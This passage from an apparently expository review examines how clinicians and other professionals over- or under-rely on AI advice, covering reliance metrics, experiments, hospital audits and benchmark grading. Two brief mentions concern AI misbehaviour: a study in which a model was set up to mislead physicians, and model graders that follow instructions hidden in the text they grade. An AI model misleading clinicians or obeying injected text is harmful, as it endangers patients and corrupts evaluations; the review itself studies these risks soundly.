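So she accepts the model's answers about as often as she should, but in the wrong cases. Her colleague accepted only 9 answers, all of them right, and the best possible result with that few is 79. His discrimination loss is therefore zero, and his reliance loss is (90 − 79) / 10 = 1.1. He would improve by accepting more answers, whereas she needs better clues about when the model is wrong.

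The benchmark of 90 is high because it assumes that someone could know in advance which answer is right. If the only useful clue is whether a scan is routine or complex, the best attainable score is the 84 calculated earlier, or 83.6 with 21 acceptances. Discrimination loss still accounts for almost all of her shortfall, but the shortfall is now 5 points instead of 11. Guo and colleagues deal with this by calculating an upper limit, which treats each case's outcome as predictable, and a lower limit, which groups similar cases and uses only group-level information.

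Guo and colleagues reanalysed three experiments, none of them with professionals. In one, people answered questions from a law school admission test with an AI's help, and the original researchers blamed over-reliance for the disappointing effect of explanations. Guo and colleagues agreed that people accepted the AI's answer more often than was ideal, but found that this barely hurt their performance. Accepting it on the wrong questions did much more harm. If so, warning people to trust the AI less would not have helped much. In an experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even a perfect choice between the two answers would hardly have beaten the AI alone. So the experiment had little chance of showing complementarity, and the researchers could have worked this out from the joint results before testing any kind of explanation.

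The method applies only to a choice between two answers, so it doesn't cover a radiologist who settles on a volume somewhere between her own estimate and the model's. A large discrimination loss also doesn't show whether an expert misjudged the model or herself.

### What the measures show about clinicians

*Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) applied many measures to four medical tasks. It reports 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions, although the groups it describes add up to 314 people. Every clinician answered both before and after seeing the AI's advice.

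| | Knee MRI | Spinal X-ray | Heart traces | Endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 12 | 7 | 21 | 274 |
| Final agreement with the AI | 71% | 72% | 79% | 81% |
| Answers changed after advice | 6% | 24% | 10% | 8% |
| Automation bias ratio | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Self-anchoring ratio | 6.94 | 0.20 | 0.96 | 1.90 |

The automation bias ratio is the chance that an expert gives up a right answer after wrong advice, divided by the chance that they keep it. The self-anchoring ratio is the chance that an expert keeps a wrong answer despite right advice, divided by the chance that they correct it. Values well above 1 indicate a bias. The radiologist with the 100 scans would score about 1.5 on the first ratio and 0.3 on the second, so she is much more easily swayed by advice than any of these groups.

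The MRI and X-ray columns show that how often experts agree with an AI reveals little about how much it helps them. The two groups ended up agreeing with the AI equally often, but the orthopaedists reading X-rays changed four times as many answers as the radiologists reading MRI scans. With the AI, the orthopaedists' odds of being right doubled, while the radiologists' rose by only 6%. The radiologists mostly kept their first answers whether the AI was right or wrong. Trusting it more on every scan would have gained them almost nothing, because the AI was right on 80% of the scans and they were right on 79%. Campagner and colleagues suggest an information campaign to make the radiologists more aware of the tool's potential, but to benefit from it they needed some way of telling which advice to accept.

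*Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026) pooled the same studies, with the endoscopy work split into three tasks. Clinicians changed their answer in 28% of disagreements with the AI, ranging from 13% for knee MRI to 44% for spinal X-rays. When the AI was right and they were wrong, they kept their answer roughly twice as often as they corrected it. Their accuracy rose by 3.5 percentage points on average. The paper concludes that under-reliance is a larger problem than automation bias, the more common worry. This is good evidence about clinicians who answer first and then see advice from an unfamiliar and usually simulated AI, but it may not apply to a tool they have used successfully for a year.

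Both papers also recommend a single score for appropriate reliance. It counts the cases in which the clinician corrected an error or kept a right answer, plus the cases of initial agreement in which the clinician's confidence rose when both were right or fell when both were wrong. For the heart trace study, which recorded no confidence ratings, one paper gives a score of 0.52 and the other 0.17. The first figure matches the score if half of the agreed cases are counted as successes, and the second matches the score if none are. The radiologist with the 100 scans could score anywhere from 0.19 to 0.89, depending on how her confidence changes on scans where her answer stays the same. If she is already completely sure of a correct answer, her confidence can't rise, so she gets no credit for it.

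The simpler pair of measures is more informative here. From the counts given earlier for the heart traces, the clinicians' relative AI reliance was 71/173 = 0.41 and their relative self-reliance was 71/83 = 0.86. The total of 1.27 means they recognised some of the wrong advice, but they were too reluctant to accept correct advice.

Some of the groups are very small. The X-ray results come from seven orthopaedists who each judged twelve images, for a total of 84 decisions. Campagner and colleagues still divide this small sample by seniority, confidence and skill, and recommend a different kind of AI support for each group, such as explanations for residents and perhaps no AI for specialists. These recommendations are best read as hypotheses to test in a larger study.

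### How far experiments resemble practice

Most of these measures need a first answer, and 20 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis' review asked for one, but asking may change what people do next. In the third experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, participants predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Some recorded a prediction before they saw the AI's, and others saw the AI's from the start. The original researchers had found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups. Guo and colleagues found that people who answered first came closer to the ideal amount of reliance but were slightly worse at choosing when to rely. A study that asks for a first answer may therefore underestimate over-reliance in a hospital where the model's mark is already on the scan when the radiologist opens it. Participants may also be unwilling to change an answer they have already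 given, which would exaggerate under-reliance.

Researchers can skip the first answer by having one group work with the model and a similar group work without it. Comparing the groups shows how much the advice changes accuracy on average, but not whether a particular error came from the model or would have happened anyway.

Participants in experiments also see far more errors than a good tool would make. Schemmer and colleagues' model was right on 86% of hotel reviews, but they selected equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so participants saw a model that was right half the time. Participants had no figures for the model's accuracy, but one who knew the 86% figure and sensibly followed the model would have appeared to rely on it too much.

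Trials plant so many errors because a model's natural errors can be too rare to study efficiently. Suppose a model is wrong on 2% of scans and radiologists would have been right on half of those. Only one scan in 100 then tests whether a radiologist keeps a right answer despite wrong advice. Measuring relative self-reliance to within ten percentage points takes about 100 such tests, or 10,000 scans. Planting errors avoids most of that work, but frequent errors also make people more suspicious. Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Bayesian Reasoning to Mitigate Over-Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, argue that improving an AI's accuracy may by itself worsen over-reliance. If they are right, experts will catch a smaller share of errors in practice than in trials, and the gap will grow as models improve.

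Most of these measures also require a known right answer; the exceptions are the questionnaires, the agreement and switch rates, and the weight of advice. The reference answer is often a panel's opinion, and small mistakes in it have large effects because the denominators are small. If the panel was wrong about two of the six scans on which the radiologist seemed to give up a correct answer, her relative self-reliance rises from 4/10 to 4/8 and her relative AI reliance from 15/20 to 17/22.

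Other work has no single right answer to compare with. A lawyer who receives a ten-page memo from a language model may keep six pages, rewrite three and delete one, which is neither acceptance nor rejection. Raees and Papangelis note that the existing measures come mostly from tasks with fixed answers and that generative AI may need different ones. A researcher could break the memo into separate claims and score each, but someone would have to check them all. *Offloading Score* (2026) instead estimates the steps a person would have taken without the tool and calculates the share that the tool saved. This measures how much of her work the lawyer hands over, but not whether she was right to do so.

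Finally, the participants have little at stake. The clinicians in the four medical tasks filled in online questionnaires about old cases, with no patient waiting and no risk of a lawsuit. *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI-Advice?* (Raees, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a review, concludes that research on reliance largely neglects realistic decisions. Measuring reliance where people actually work would remedy this.

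### Measuring reliance in daily work

The easiest way to collect data is to keep an override log, which records when an expert's final answer differs from the model's. ThinkTech's *Overreliance on AI*, a guide for organisations, suggests that an override rate below 5% may indicate rubber-stamping in work where some disagreement is expected. It recommends comparing the rate with the one from the first weeks of use, when people were more vigilant. The 5% threshold is a rule of thumb at best. If a model is right on 98% of scans, a perfect radiologist would override it on only 2%. A falling rate could mean either that the radiologists have become careless or that a software update has improved the model.

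A log also lacks the expert's first answer. A hospital could collect it by asking radiologists to record their own reading before seeing the model's on a small random share of scans. That would be enough to calculate relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance over several months, provided someone later established the right answers. The hospital could also compare override rates on these scans with those on the rest to find out whether recording a reading first changes the radiologists' behaviour.

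Independent readers can establish the right answers by auditing a sample of scans without seeing what the model or the first radiologist concluded. The sample needs to include accepted answers as well as overrides. Suppose a hospital reads 10,000 scans in a year, and its radiologists override the model on 500 and accept its answer on 9,500. Auditors examine 100 of each and find that 40 of the overrides and 2 of the accepted answers are wrong. This suggests that over the year there were 200 mistaken overrides and 190 wrong answers accepted. An audit of overrides alone would have missed nearly half the mistakes. But the estimate of 190 is very rough because it is based on only two errors, and the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to nearly 700. The hospital should therefore audit many more accepted answers than overrides.

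The hospital can also seed errors by adding cases with deliberately wrong model outputs to the normal list, then count how many the radiologists catch. This produces many tests of over-reliance in a short time. If they catch 40 out of 50, the true catch rate is probably between 67% and 89%. The seeded errors have to resemble the model's real ones, since radiologists will catch crude mistakes more easily. The hospital must also intercept every uncaught error before it affects a patient. ThinkTech warns that people who know they are being tested may not behave normally. Seeding too many errors would also teach radiologists to expect them, which is the same problem the experiments have.

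Outcome follow-up means waiting to see what happens to the patient. It needs no panel of experts, but it reveals some errors much more easily than others. If the radiologist accepts a false alarm, the next scan will probably reveal the mistake. If she dismisses a correct warning, the patient goes home, and the hospital may not learn of the bleed unless it gets worse and the patient returns there. Follow-up is therefore better at detecting over-reliance on the model's alarms than under-reliance. Bail decisions have a similar problem, since a court can observe whether a released defendant commits a crime but not what a jailed one would have done. A hospital can detect more under-reliance by rescanning a random sample of patients whose warnings the radiologists dismissed, if a second scan is safe and the patients agree. Treatment also makes outcomes harder to interpret, because a patient who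 recovers after treatment for a suspected bleed may never have had one.

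## What experts do when the model is right and when it is wrong

Experts sometimes rely too much on AI and sometimes too little, even within one specialty. In one experiment, radiologists made errors by following an AI's advice, and in another they ignored advice that was better than their own readings. Much of the difference depends on how the researchers presented the advice and what they compared the results with.

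### When the advice is wrong

The best-known evidence of over-reliance comes from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast finding is. Each image was shown with a grade that supposedly came from an AI, but the researchers had chosen the grades, and 12 of them were wrong. When the suggested grade was right, radiologists at every level of experience graded about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists graded 19.8% correctly and very experienced ones 45.5%.

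Training in how AI fails doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a study of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from GPT-4o. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six suggestions. *When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of these errors. A woman had drooping eyelids, weakness that grew during the day and the antibodies typical of myasthenia gravis. The AI suggested ALS instead and cited an electrical test of her muscles that did not appear in the physicians' case notes.

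Physicians who had the flawed suggestions averaged 73.3% on a score for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points across all six cases. Only three of those cases had flawed suggestions, so if the two groups did equally well on the other three, the loss on the flawed ones was about 28 points. All the physicians had taken the course, so we can't tell from the trial whether they would have done even worse without it. Qazi and colleagues later tested a warning signal as a further safeguard.

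Both experiments compare wrong advice with right advice, which makes the harm look larger than it is. Suppose a radiologist reads 75% of scans correctly on her own, 85% with right advice and 73% with wrong advice. Wrong advice lowers her score by 2 points, but the two advised scores differ by 12. Neither Dratsch nor Qazi had a group that worked without advice. Inexperienced radiologists would surely have scored above 19.8% alone, but the experiment doesn't show by how much.

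Wrong AI advice can leave clinicians less accurate than no advice. Bihorac reports that in a 2023 study led by Sarah Jabbour, 457 US clinicians assessed cases of acute respiratory failure, and their accuracy was 11.3 percentage points lower when they saw predictions from a systematically biased AI than when they worked without AI.

In practice, a doctor sees many patients and might learn from their outcomes that a tool is wrong. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this with 223 people who said they were doctors. In the first of two experiments, each doctor saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The doctor decided whether to give each patient the drug, then saw whether the patient recovered. In both groups, 70% of patients recovered with the drug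 and 20% without it, so the labels were meaningless. Yet the doctors treated 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and only 56% of the others. Afterwards, they rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, but their average rating was 69.5 for the patients labelled highly sensitive and 51 for the others.

The doctors' own choices partly hid the error from them. They gave the drug to more of the "sensitive" patients, so more of those patients got better. Based on the average treatment rates, about 65% of them got better, compared with 48% of the rest. A doctor who looked only at these totals would have concluded that the AI was right. To find the error, she had to compare treated patients in one group with treated patients in the other.

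The doctors did not have this excuse in the second experiment. The drug had no effect, since 70% of patients recovered whether or not they took it, whatever their label. The doctors still rated its effect at 67.6 for one group and 47.2 for the other, when the right answer was zero for both.

The doctors were sensible to follow the labels at first, because they knew nothing else about the patients. Vinas and colleagues add that medical training teaches doctors to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. This defence is weaker for the ratings, which the doctors gave after seeing 60 outcomes. In the first experiment, doctors who thought the AI reliable followed its labels no more closely than doctors who doubted it, another sign that people's trust in an AI can differ from their reliance on it. But the result may have little to do with AI as such, because members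 of the public had made the same mistakes in an earlier version where the instructions did not explicitly attribute the labels to an AI.

All these errors were accidental or were meant to simulate accidental ones. In October 2026, researchers reported that physicians did much worse when someone had set up a model to mislead them.

### When the advice is right

AI advice clearly helps in some kinds of work. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews two large successes in screening. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, breast screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard reading by two radiologists. In a colonoscopy trial with 685 patients, doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of patients when an AI marked suspicious spots and in 40.4% when it didn't. Tools like the colonoscopy one mostly point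 to spots the doctor hasn't noticed, which she can judge as soon as she looks at them, without having to give up an opinion she has already formed.

The evidence of under-reliance is stronger for diagnosis from written cases. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 US physicians had an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 in addition to their normal reference works. Their median score was 76%, compared with 74% for physicians without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

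Some of the physicians probably saw excellent answers and rejected them, but the trial doesn't establish this. The researchers refined their own prompt over several rounds and gave the model the questions along with each case. The physicians had to write their own prompts, and nine of the 25 with access had used ChatGPT at most once. Some of them may never have seen an answer as good as those that scored 92%. The scoring also gave points for listing findings for and against each diagnosis, which a language model does quickly and at length. The model's score came from only three runs through the cases, so its lead over the physicians without access could plausibly have been from 2 to 30 points.

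Goh and colleagues' trial took place in late 2023, and later results are more favourable. In *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians with an AI came much closer to the score of the AI alone. Mitchell (2025), in *Better Together*, reports a trial in which physicians with a chatbot did better on several patient-care tasks than physicians without one, and spent more time on each case. That trial was published in 2025 but also used GPT-4, so it is stronger evidence that the task matters than of what newer models change. Sánchez concludes that AI improves detection but not open-ended diagnosis. The claim about diagnosis rests on Goh and colleagues' trial alone, and looks too pessimistic given the later results.

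As models improve, experts who keep their own answers as often as before miss more chances to correct their mistakes. Medical Economics reports that OpenAI's o3, since superseded, put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internal medicine physicians scored 15.9% on a subset of 302.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked professional radiologists to estimate the probability of various findings on chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI's probabilities beside the image and sometimes without. The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, yet its predictions did not improve their readings on average. Compared with an ideal reader who combines evidence by the rules of probability, the radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own impression. They also showed correlation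 neglect, treating the two as independent although both came largely from the same image. The researchers concluded that, unless these errors can be corrected, a hospital would usually do better to give a case either to the radiologist or to the AI than to have them share it.

That experiment also used an older image model, but *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (October 2026) suggests the opposite. Doctors diagnosed ear disease from camera images, saw an AI's diagnosis and then answered again. They initially disagreed with the AI in 499 of 1,300 assessments and switched to its answer in 395 of those (79%). In these disagreements, their final diagnosis was right 96% of the time when they accepted the AI's answer and only 32% of the time when they rejected it. Across all the assessments, they corrected 384 errors and turned 46 right answers into wrong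 ones, so accuracy rose by 26 percentage points.

Of the 46 correct answers that the doctors changed to wrong ones, 33 had matched the AI's. Bad advice can't explain those changes, and perhaps the doctors had second thoughts when they looked again. The other 13 are few compared with the 384 wrong answers that the doctors corrected. The doctors would still have gained from accepting the AI's advice more often, because most of their rejections ended in a wrong diagnosis. But there were more than two possible diseases, so the AI was not necessarily right each time they were wrong.

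### Whether seniority protects

The very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study resisted wrong advice better than the inexperienced ones, but still got most of the images with wrong advice wrong. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, found almost complete resistance to wrong advice much earlier in radiologists' careers. They gave 20 radiology residents written reports of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI's estimate of the cancer risk. Ten residents were early in their training, and the other ten had finished a rotation in breast imaging. The table shows the share of correct answers in both experiments, counting the residents' recommendations for what to do next as their answers.

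| | Advice right | Advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, early residents | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, advanced residents | 90.7% | 89.3% |

The residents were probably fooled less than the veterans because their task was easier, since someone with only one rotation of experience is unlikely to be a better judge than a veteran. The residents' reports already described the findings in words, so anyone who had learned the grading scale could work out the answer without the AI. The AI's wrong estimates were also far off, by 33 to 80 percentage points. The advanced residents noticed the errors, and their median confidence in the AI's estimate was 5 out of 5 when it was right and 1 when it was wrong. Among early residents, it was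 4 and 3. Dratsch's radiologists had to find the signs of cancer in the image themselves, and a suggested grade could change what they thought they saw.

The bottom row also shows that the advanced residents did about equally well with right and wrong advice, so right advice barely helped them. That does no harm when they already know the answer, but it would hurt them on cases where the AI is more likely to be right than they are.

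In the ear study, professors resisted the AI's advice more than senior residents did, but they were not visibly better at choosing when to resist it. After disagreeing with the AI, professors accepted its answer 66% of the time, senior residents 84% and junior residents 80%. When they rejected its answer, professors were right in 11 of 26 cases and senior residents in 14 of 30. Only the junior residents were clearly worse, at 8 of 48.

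Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment in which medical students deferred to wrong AI advice noticeably more than experienced primary care doctors did. Xu, one of the researchers, suggests that experienced doctors check the AI's explanation against what they already know, while students treat it as part of the evidence. But *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) found that among 140 radiologists reading chest X-rays, years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI did not reliably predict who gained from assistance. All of them were practising radiologists, so they differed from each other much less than students differ from doctors.

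Seniority may protect experts only when it gives them their own evidence about the case at hand, which would reconcile these results. A rotation in breast imaging gives a doctor such evidence when she reads a written breast report. The doctors in Vinas and colleagues' experiments had practised for 11 to 13 years on average, but none of that experience applied to an invented disease, and the labels misled them much as they had misled the public. A hospital that relies on senior staff to catch a model's errors should therefore ask how many similar cases they have seen, which may be few for a rare disease.

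The protection may also wear off. Sánchez cites a study in which doctors working without AI found an adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies before AI came into routine use and 22.4% afterward. Because the study compared two periods, something other than AI may have caused the drop, and Sánchez treats the result as a signal that needs confirming.

### Why experts misjudge advice

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one considers. It can lead experts to accept a wrong AI answer or reject a correct one, depending on whether the AI's answer or their own comes first. The radiologists in Dratsch's study and the doctors in Vinas's saw the AI's output before settling on an answer, and tended to follow it. In the studies that Cabitza and colleagues pooled, clinicians answered first and tended to keep their own answers, even when the AI was right.

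Anchoring can't fully explain these results, though. The doctors in the ear study also answered first, yet they deferred to the AI in 79% of disagreements. Agarwal's radiologists saw the AI's probabilities together with the image, yet gave them too little weight. The doctors in the ear study may have deferred because the AI was good, as it was right in at least 76% of the disagreements. They had also been wrong on at least 30% of the images by themselves and may have known that they needed help.

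A more recent worry is that a language model can give fluent, plausible reasons for a wrong diagnosis. In Qazi's trial, a reader who found each sentence reasonable might not have noticed that the muscle test wasn't in the case notes. NEJM Clinician calls this a "fluency trap". Fluency probably adds to over-reliance, but over-reliance also occurs without it. Dratsch's radiologists saw only a grade on a scale, and the effect on them was larger than in any of the trials with written advice.

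The source of the advice also seems to matter little once doctors read it. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) reports a randomised study from October 2026 in which internal medicine faculty read consultation advice. They rated the AI's advice as highly as a human specialist's and adopted its recommendations at nearly identical rates, whichever source they believed it came from. This is evidence against both a general aversion to AI and a special awe of it among these doctors. It doesn't show that they relied on the advice appropriately, since people can be equally uncritical of a machine and a colleague.

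Time pressure is a plausible explanation, but it is largely untested here. Qazi's physicians had about 12 minutes per case and Goh's about 10, which is enough to read a suggestion but perhaps not to look up each claim in it. Neither trial varied the time allowed, so their results don't show how much it mattered. The physicians in the trial Mitchell describes took longer with a chatbot and did better, which at least suggests that advice helps more when doctors have time to think about it.

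Liability gives doctors a reason to follow advice they don't believe. Bettelheim (2026) discussed this in November in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, citing Michael Bernstein's 2025 experiment with mock jurors. Besides the missed brain bleed, the jurors considered a radiologist who missed a fatal lung cancer. When the AI had flagged the cancer, 78.7% sided with the plaintiff. Courts have set few precedents, so doctors can do little more than guess how a jury would react. Researchers at Johns Hopkins have also found that people consistently hold physicians more liable than the AI's vendor, the hospital that adopted it or the regulator. In November, the American Medical Association called for laws to shield clinicians when AI products harm patients.

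This pressure pushes the radiologist to accept the model's alarms but gives her no reason to accept an all-clear that contradicts her own finding. If it strongly affected behaviour, experts would over-rely on false alarms much more than on false reassurance. The trials can't test that prediction, because nobody could sue the participants over a fictitious patient.

Liability may also stop doctors from consulting an AI. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Liability Concerns* (2023) describes a mathematical model by Dai and colleagues in which doctors choose whether to consult one. A doctor who consults it on an uncertain case and then departs from its recommendation takes on a legal risk she would have avoided by not asking. In the model, doctors therefore overuse the AI when they expect it to agree with them and avoid it when they are unsure, which is when a second opinion is most useful. No experiment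 has yet confirmed that real doctors do this. If they do, a hospital's record of how often doctors override the AI would look reassuring because the hard cases would be missing from it.

### Evidence from other professions

Fewer controlled studies of reliance have tested professionals outside medicine. The clearest case of under-reliance comes from forecasting. *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that lay people often gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. National security professionals, who make forecasts as part of their work, relied on the algorithm's advice less than lay people did and were less accurate as a result. The study predates language models, but it shows the same danger as the ear professors' rejections. Experience makes people readier to dismiss advice, which helps only when the advice is wrong.

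The best study of over-reliance is *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2023), which tested 758 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group. It included a business problem designed so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong, while a careful reader of the accompanying interviews could get it right. On this problem, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than consultants with no AI. Because the comparison was with people who had no AI, the gap measures the harm from having GPT-4, unlike the gap in Qazi's trial. Consultants given a short introduction to using the model did no better than the rest. On a set of tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants who had it worked faster and produced better work. The consultants saw the two kinds of task as about equally suitable for GPT-4.

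Using AI can slow experts down even in programming, where they can run a suggestion to see whether it works. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), at the research group METR, had 16 experienced open-source developers complete 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and randomly chose which tasks allowed AI. The developers accepted fewer than half of the AI's suggestions, so they did not seem to trust it blindly. Reading, testing and repairing suggestions took time, and the developers were 19% slower with AI than without it. They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards still believed it had made them 20% faster.

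The tools have improved greatly since then. METR's 2026 follow-up suggested that AI now makes developers faster, but the size of the gain is uncertain because many developers no longer wanted to do certain tasks without AI and kept those tasks out of the experiment. The first study's lesson about self-knowledge doesn't depend on the tools. The developers in that study judged individual suggestions critically but were still wrong about whether using the AI was helping them, even after weeks of practice.

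Fewer experiments of this kind include practising lawyers or scientists. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of legal work, but its 127 participants were law students. AI improved much of their work, though one of the two tools also led to more invented material in it. The trial doesn't show whether a lawyer with twenty years' experience would have caught the inventions. The medical evidence suggests that this would depend on how well she knew that area of law.

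## Learning where a model fails: test results, documentation and feedback

An expert who knows too little about a case to judge an answer may still know how often the model gets such cases wrong. She can learn this from test results and documentation, or by using the model and finding out later which answers were right. Most experts start with a published score, which is an average over questions that someone else chose.

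### What a published score measures

If a vendor reports that its model answers 92% of the questions on a medical test correctly, the radiologist first needs to know how closely the test resembles her work, including who phrased the questions and what the model was given. In Goh and colleagues' trial, for example, GPT-4 scored 92% with a prompt the researchers had refined. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of the AI summaries in Google's search results, turned each of 1,445 multi-turn medical conversations into a single search query by joining everything the user had said, which few patients would do.

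Some tests come much closer to practice. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used tasks written by former lawyers at large US firms, such as revising an indemnification clause in the client's favour. A lawyer who does this kind of work can quickly tell whether the tasks are like hers.

She should also find out who decided what counts as a good answer. Tests of memos and other open-ended answers usually use a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each. Physicians wrote the 41,180 criteria used in the Google study. Most criteria applied to only one conversation each, and about 30% described content that an answer should avoid. In the first version of *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on summarising clinical evidence, a script drafted the rubrics and physicians had not finished reviewing them. A score on that version measures how well an agent matched the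 author's template, which physicians may still change.

Another AI model often does the grading, as GPT-4.1 did in the Google study. This is cheap, but *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and models grade legal answers, reports that model graders tend to favour long answers and can follow instructions hidden in the text they grade. The review also found no study that had tested whether model graders give credit for a defensible legal solution that the rubric's author didn't foresee.

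### How far graders agree

Human grading is also imperfect, because graders disagree. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on whether a model's answer to a health question met a given criterion. Two physicians usually judged each case, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. A grader can match only one of two physicians who disagree, so even an ideal grader could match only about 89% of the individual verdicts (all of those in the 77.5% of cases where the physicians agreed, and half of the rest).

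The physicians were about equally strict, so their disagreements mostly cancel out in a large total. If a second physician regraded 1,000 verdicts, she would reverse more than 200 of them, but the overall score might barely change. The score for a small group of cases is much less reliable. If a rare disease had only twelve verdicts, two or three reversals in the same direction would change its score by about 20 points.

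Better test questions can reduce the disagreement. Physicians split on 28% of cases when the question lacked context or was ambiguously phrased, but on only 13% when the question was clear, whether or not the medicine itself was uncertain. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), which compared two groups of physicians grading answers in Chinese, the hardest answers to agree on were often plausible ones that left something implicit, such as when the patient should seek emergency care.

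Lawyers disagree at least as visibly. Nagl describes a German mock exam in which 15 or 16 people graded each script on an 18-point scale, and a script's highest and lowest grades differed by 6.5 points on average. Detailed criteria help graders agree. In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025), agreement between legal experts rose by 11% when they judged each legal point in an answer separately instead of rating the whole answer from 1 to 5.

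But agreement on the details doesn't guarantee that a rubric measures quality. Yang and colleagues had a model write answers to 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, by instructing it to be excellent, good or intermediate. Fifty-one practising lawyers then either scored the answers with expert-written rubrics or chose the better of two. In the direct comparisons, lawyers picked the answer that was meant to be better 67% of the time. That answer got the higher rubric score only 54% of the time, barely more than chance. The two answers got the same points on about three quarters of the criteria.

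This result is weaker evidence against rubrics than it seems, because the "excellent" answers were longer, and length may account for about two thirds of the lawyers' preference for them. The small difference in rubric scores may therefore be accurate. A lawyer can reasonably use a rubric score to check whether a model covers the required points, but not to decide which of two models writes the more persuasive brief.

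### Results by type of case

A hospital can avoid many of these problems with a local test. It takes 1,000 consecutive scans whose diagnoses were later confirmed, runs the model on them, and has its radiologists read them without seeing the model's answers. The results might look like this:

| Type of scan | Scans | Model right | Radiologists right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, no earlier brain surgery | 888 | 739 (83%) | 626 (70%) |
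| Adults, after brain surgery | 100 | 50 (50%) | 65 (65%) |
| Children | 12 | 11 (92%) | 9 (75%) |
| All | 1,000 | 800 (80%) | 700 (70%) |

Based on the overall figures alone, the radiologist would have reason to prefer the model's answer, but the breakdown gives her a reason to prefer her own after brain surgery. If there are two possible answers and her errors are independent of the model's, the model is right in about two thirds of their disagreements on adults without surgery, but in only 35% of those after surgery. The hospital has both sets of answers, so it could improve on this estimate by counting how often the model was right when the two disagreed.

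The main weakness of breakdowns is that some groups contain few cases, as the row for children shows. With 11 right out of 12, the model's true accuracy on children could be anywhere from about 65% to 99%. The hospital should report that range or collect more scans, because a radiologist who sees only "92%" might trust the model most on the group with the least evidence.

Researchers can choose the groups by patient or by disease. The sepsis model described earlier lost much of its advantage in patients with several abnormal organ systems. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) grouped diseases by how common they are and found that AI assistance made physicians' performance more even across them, particularly on rare diseases, where physicians were weakest without it. Assisted accuracy was still only 47% to 50% in one of these comparisons,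 so a large benefit from the AI doesn't mean its answers are safe to accept.

Developers often publish long documents, called model cards, that describe how they built and tested a model. For daily use, a radiologist would be better off with a single page containing the table above, the model version and settings that the hospital tested, the date of the test, the source of the confirmed diagnoses and a few typical errors.

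There is little direct evidence on whether such fact sheets improve decisions. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which some participants saw how accurate an AI was on the type of case in front of them. The AI was 73% accurate at both classifying birds and spotting fake hotel reviews. Working alone, people scored 81% on birds and 55% on reviews. With the AI, they scored 90% on birds and 69% on reviews, so on reviews they would have done better to follow the AI every time. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI. These totals don't isolate the effect of the accuracy descriptions, but they suggest that such descriptions won't make up for a person's inability to judge the case.

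### Repeated and reworded questions

Most tests ask each question once. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) asked 18 current models 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. From these answers, they estimated how often a model would get all four variants right four times in a row, 16 correct answers in all. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 86% on this stricter measure.

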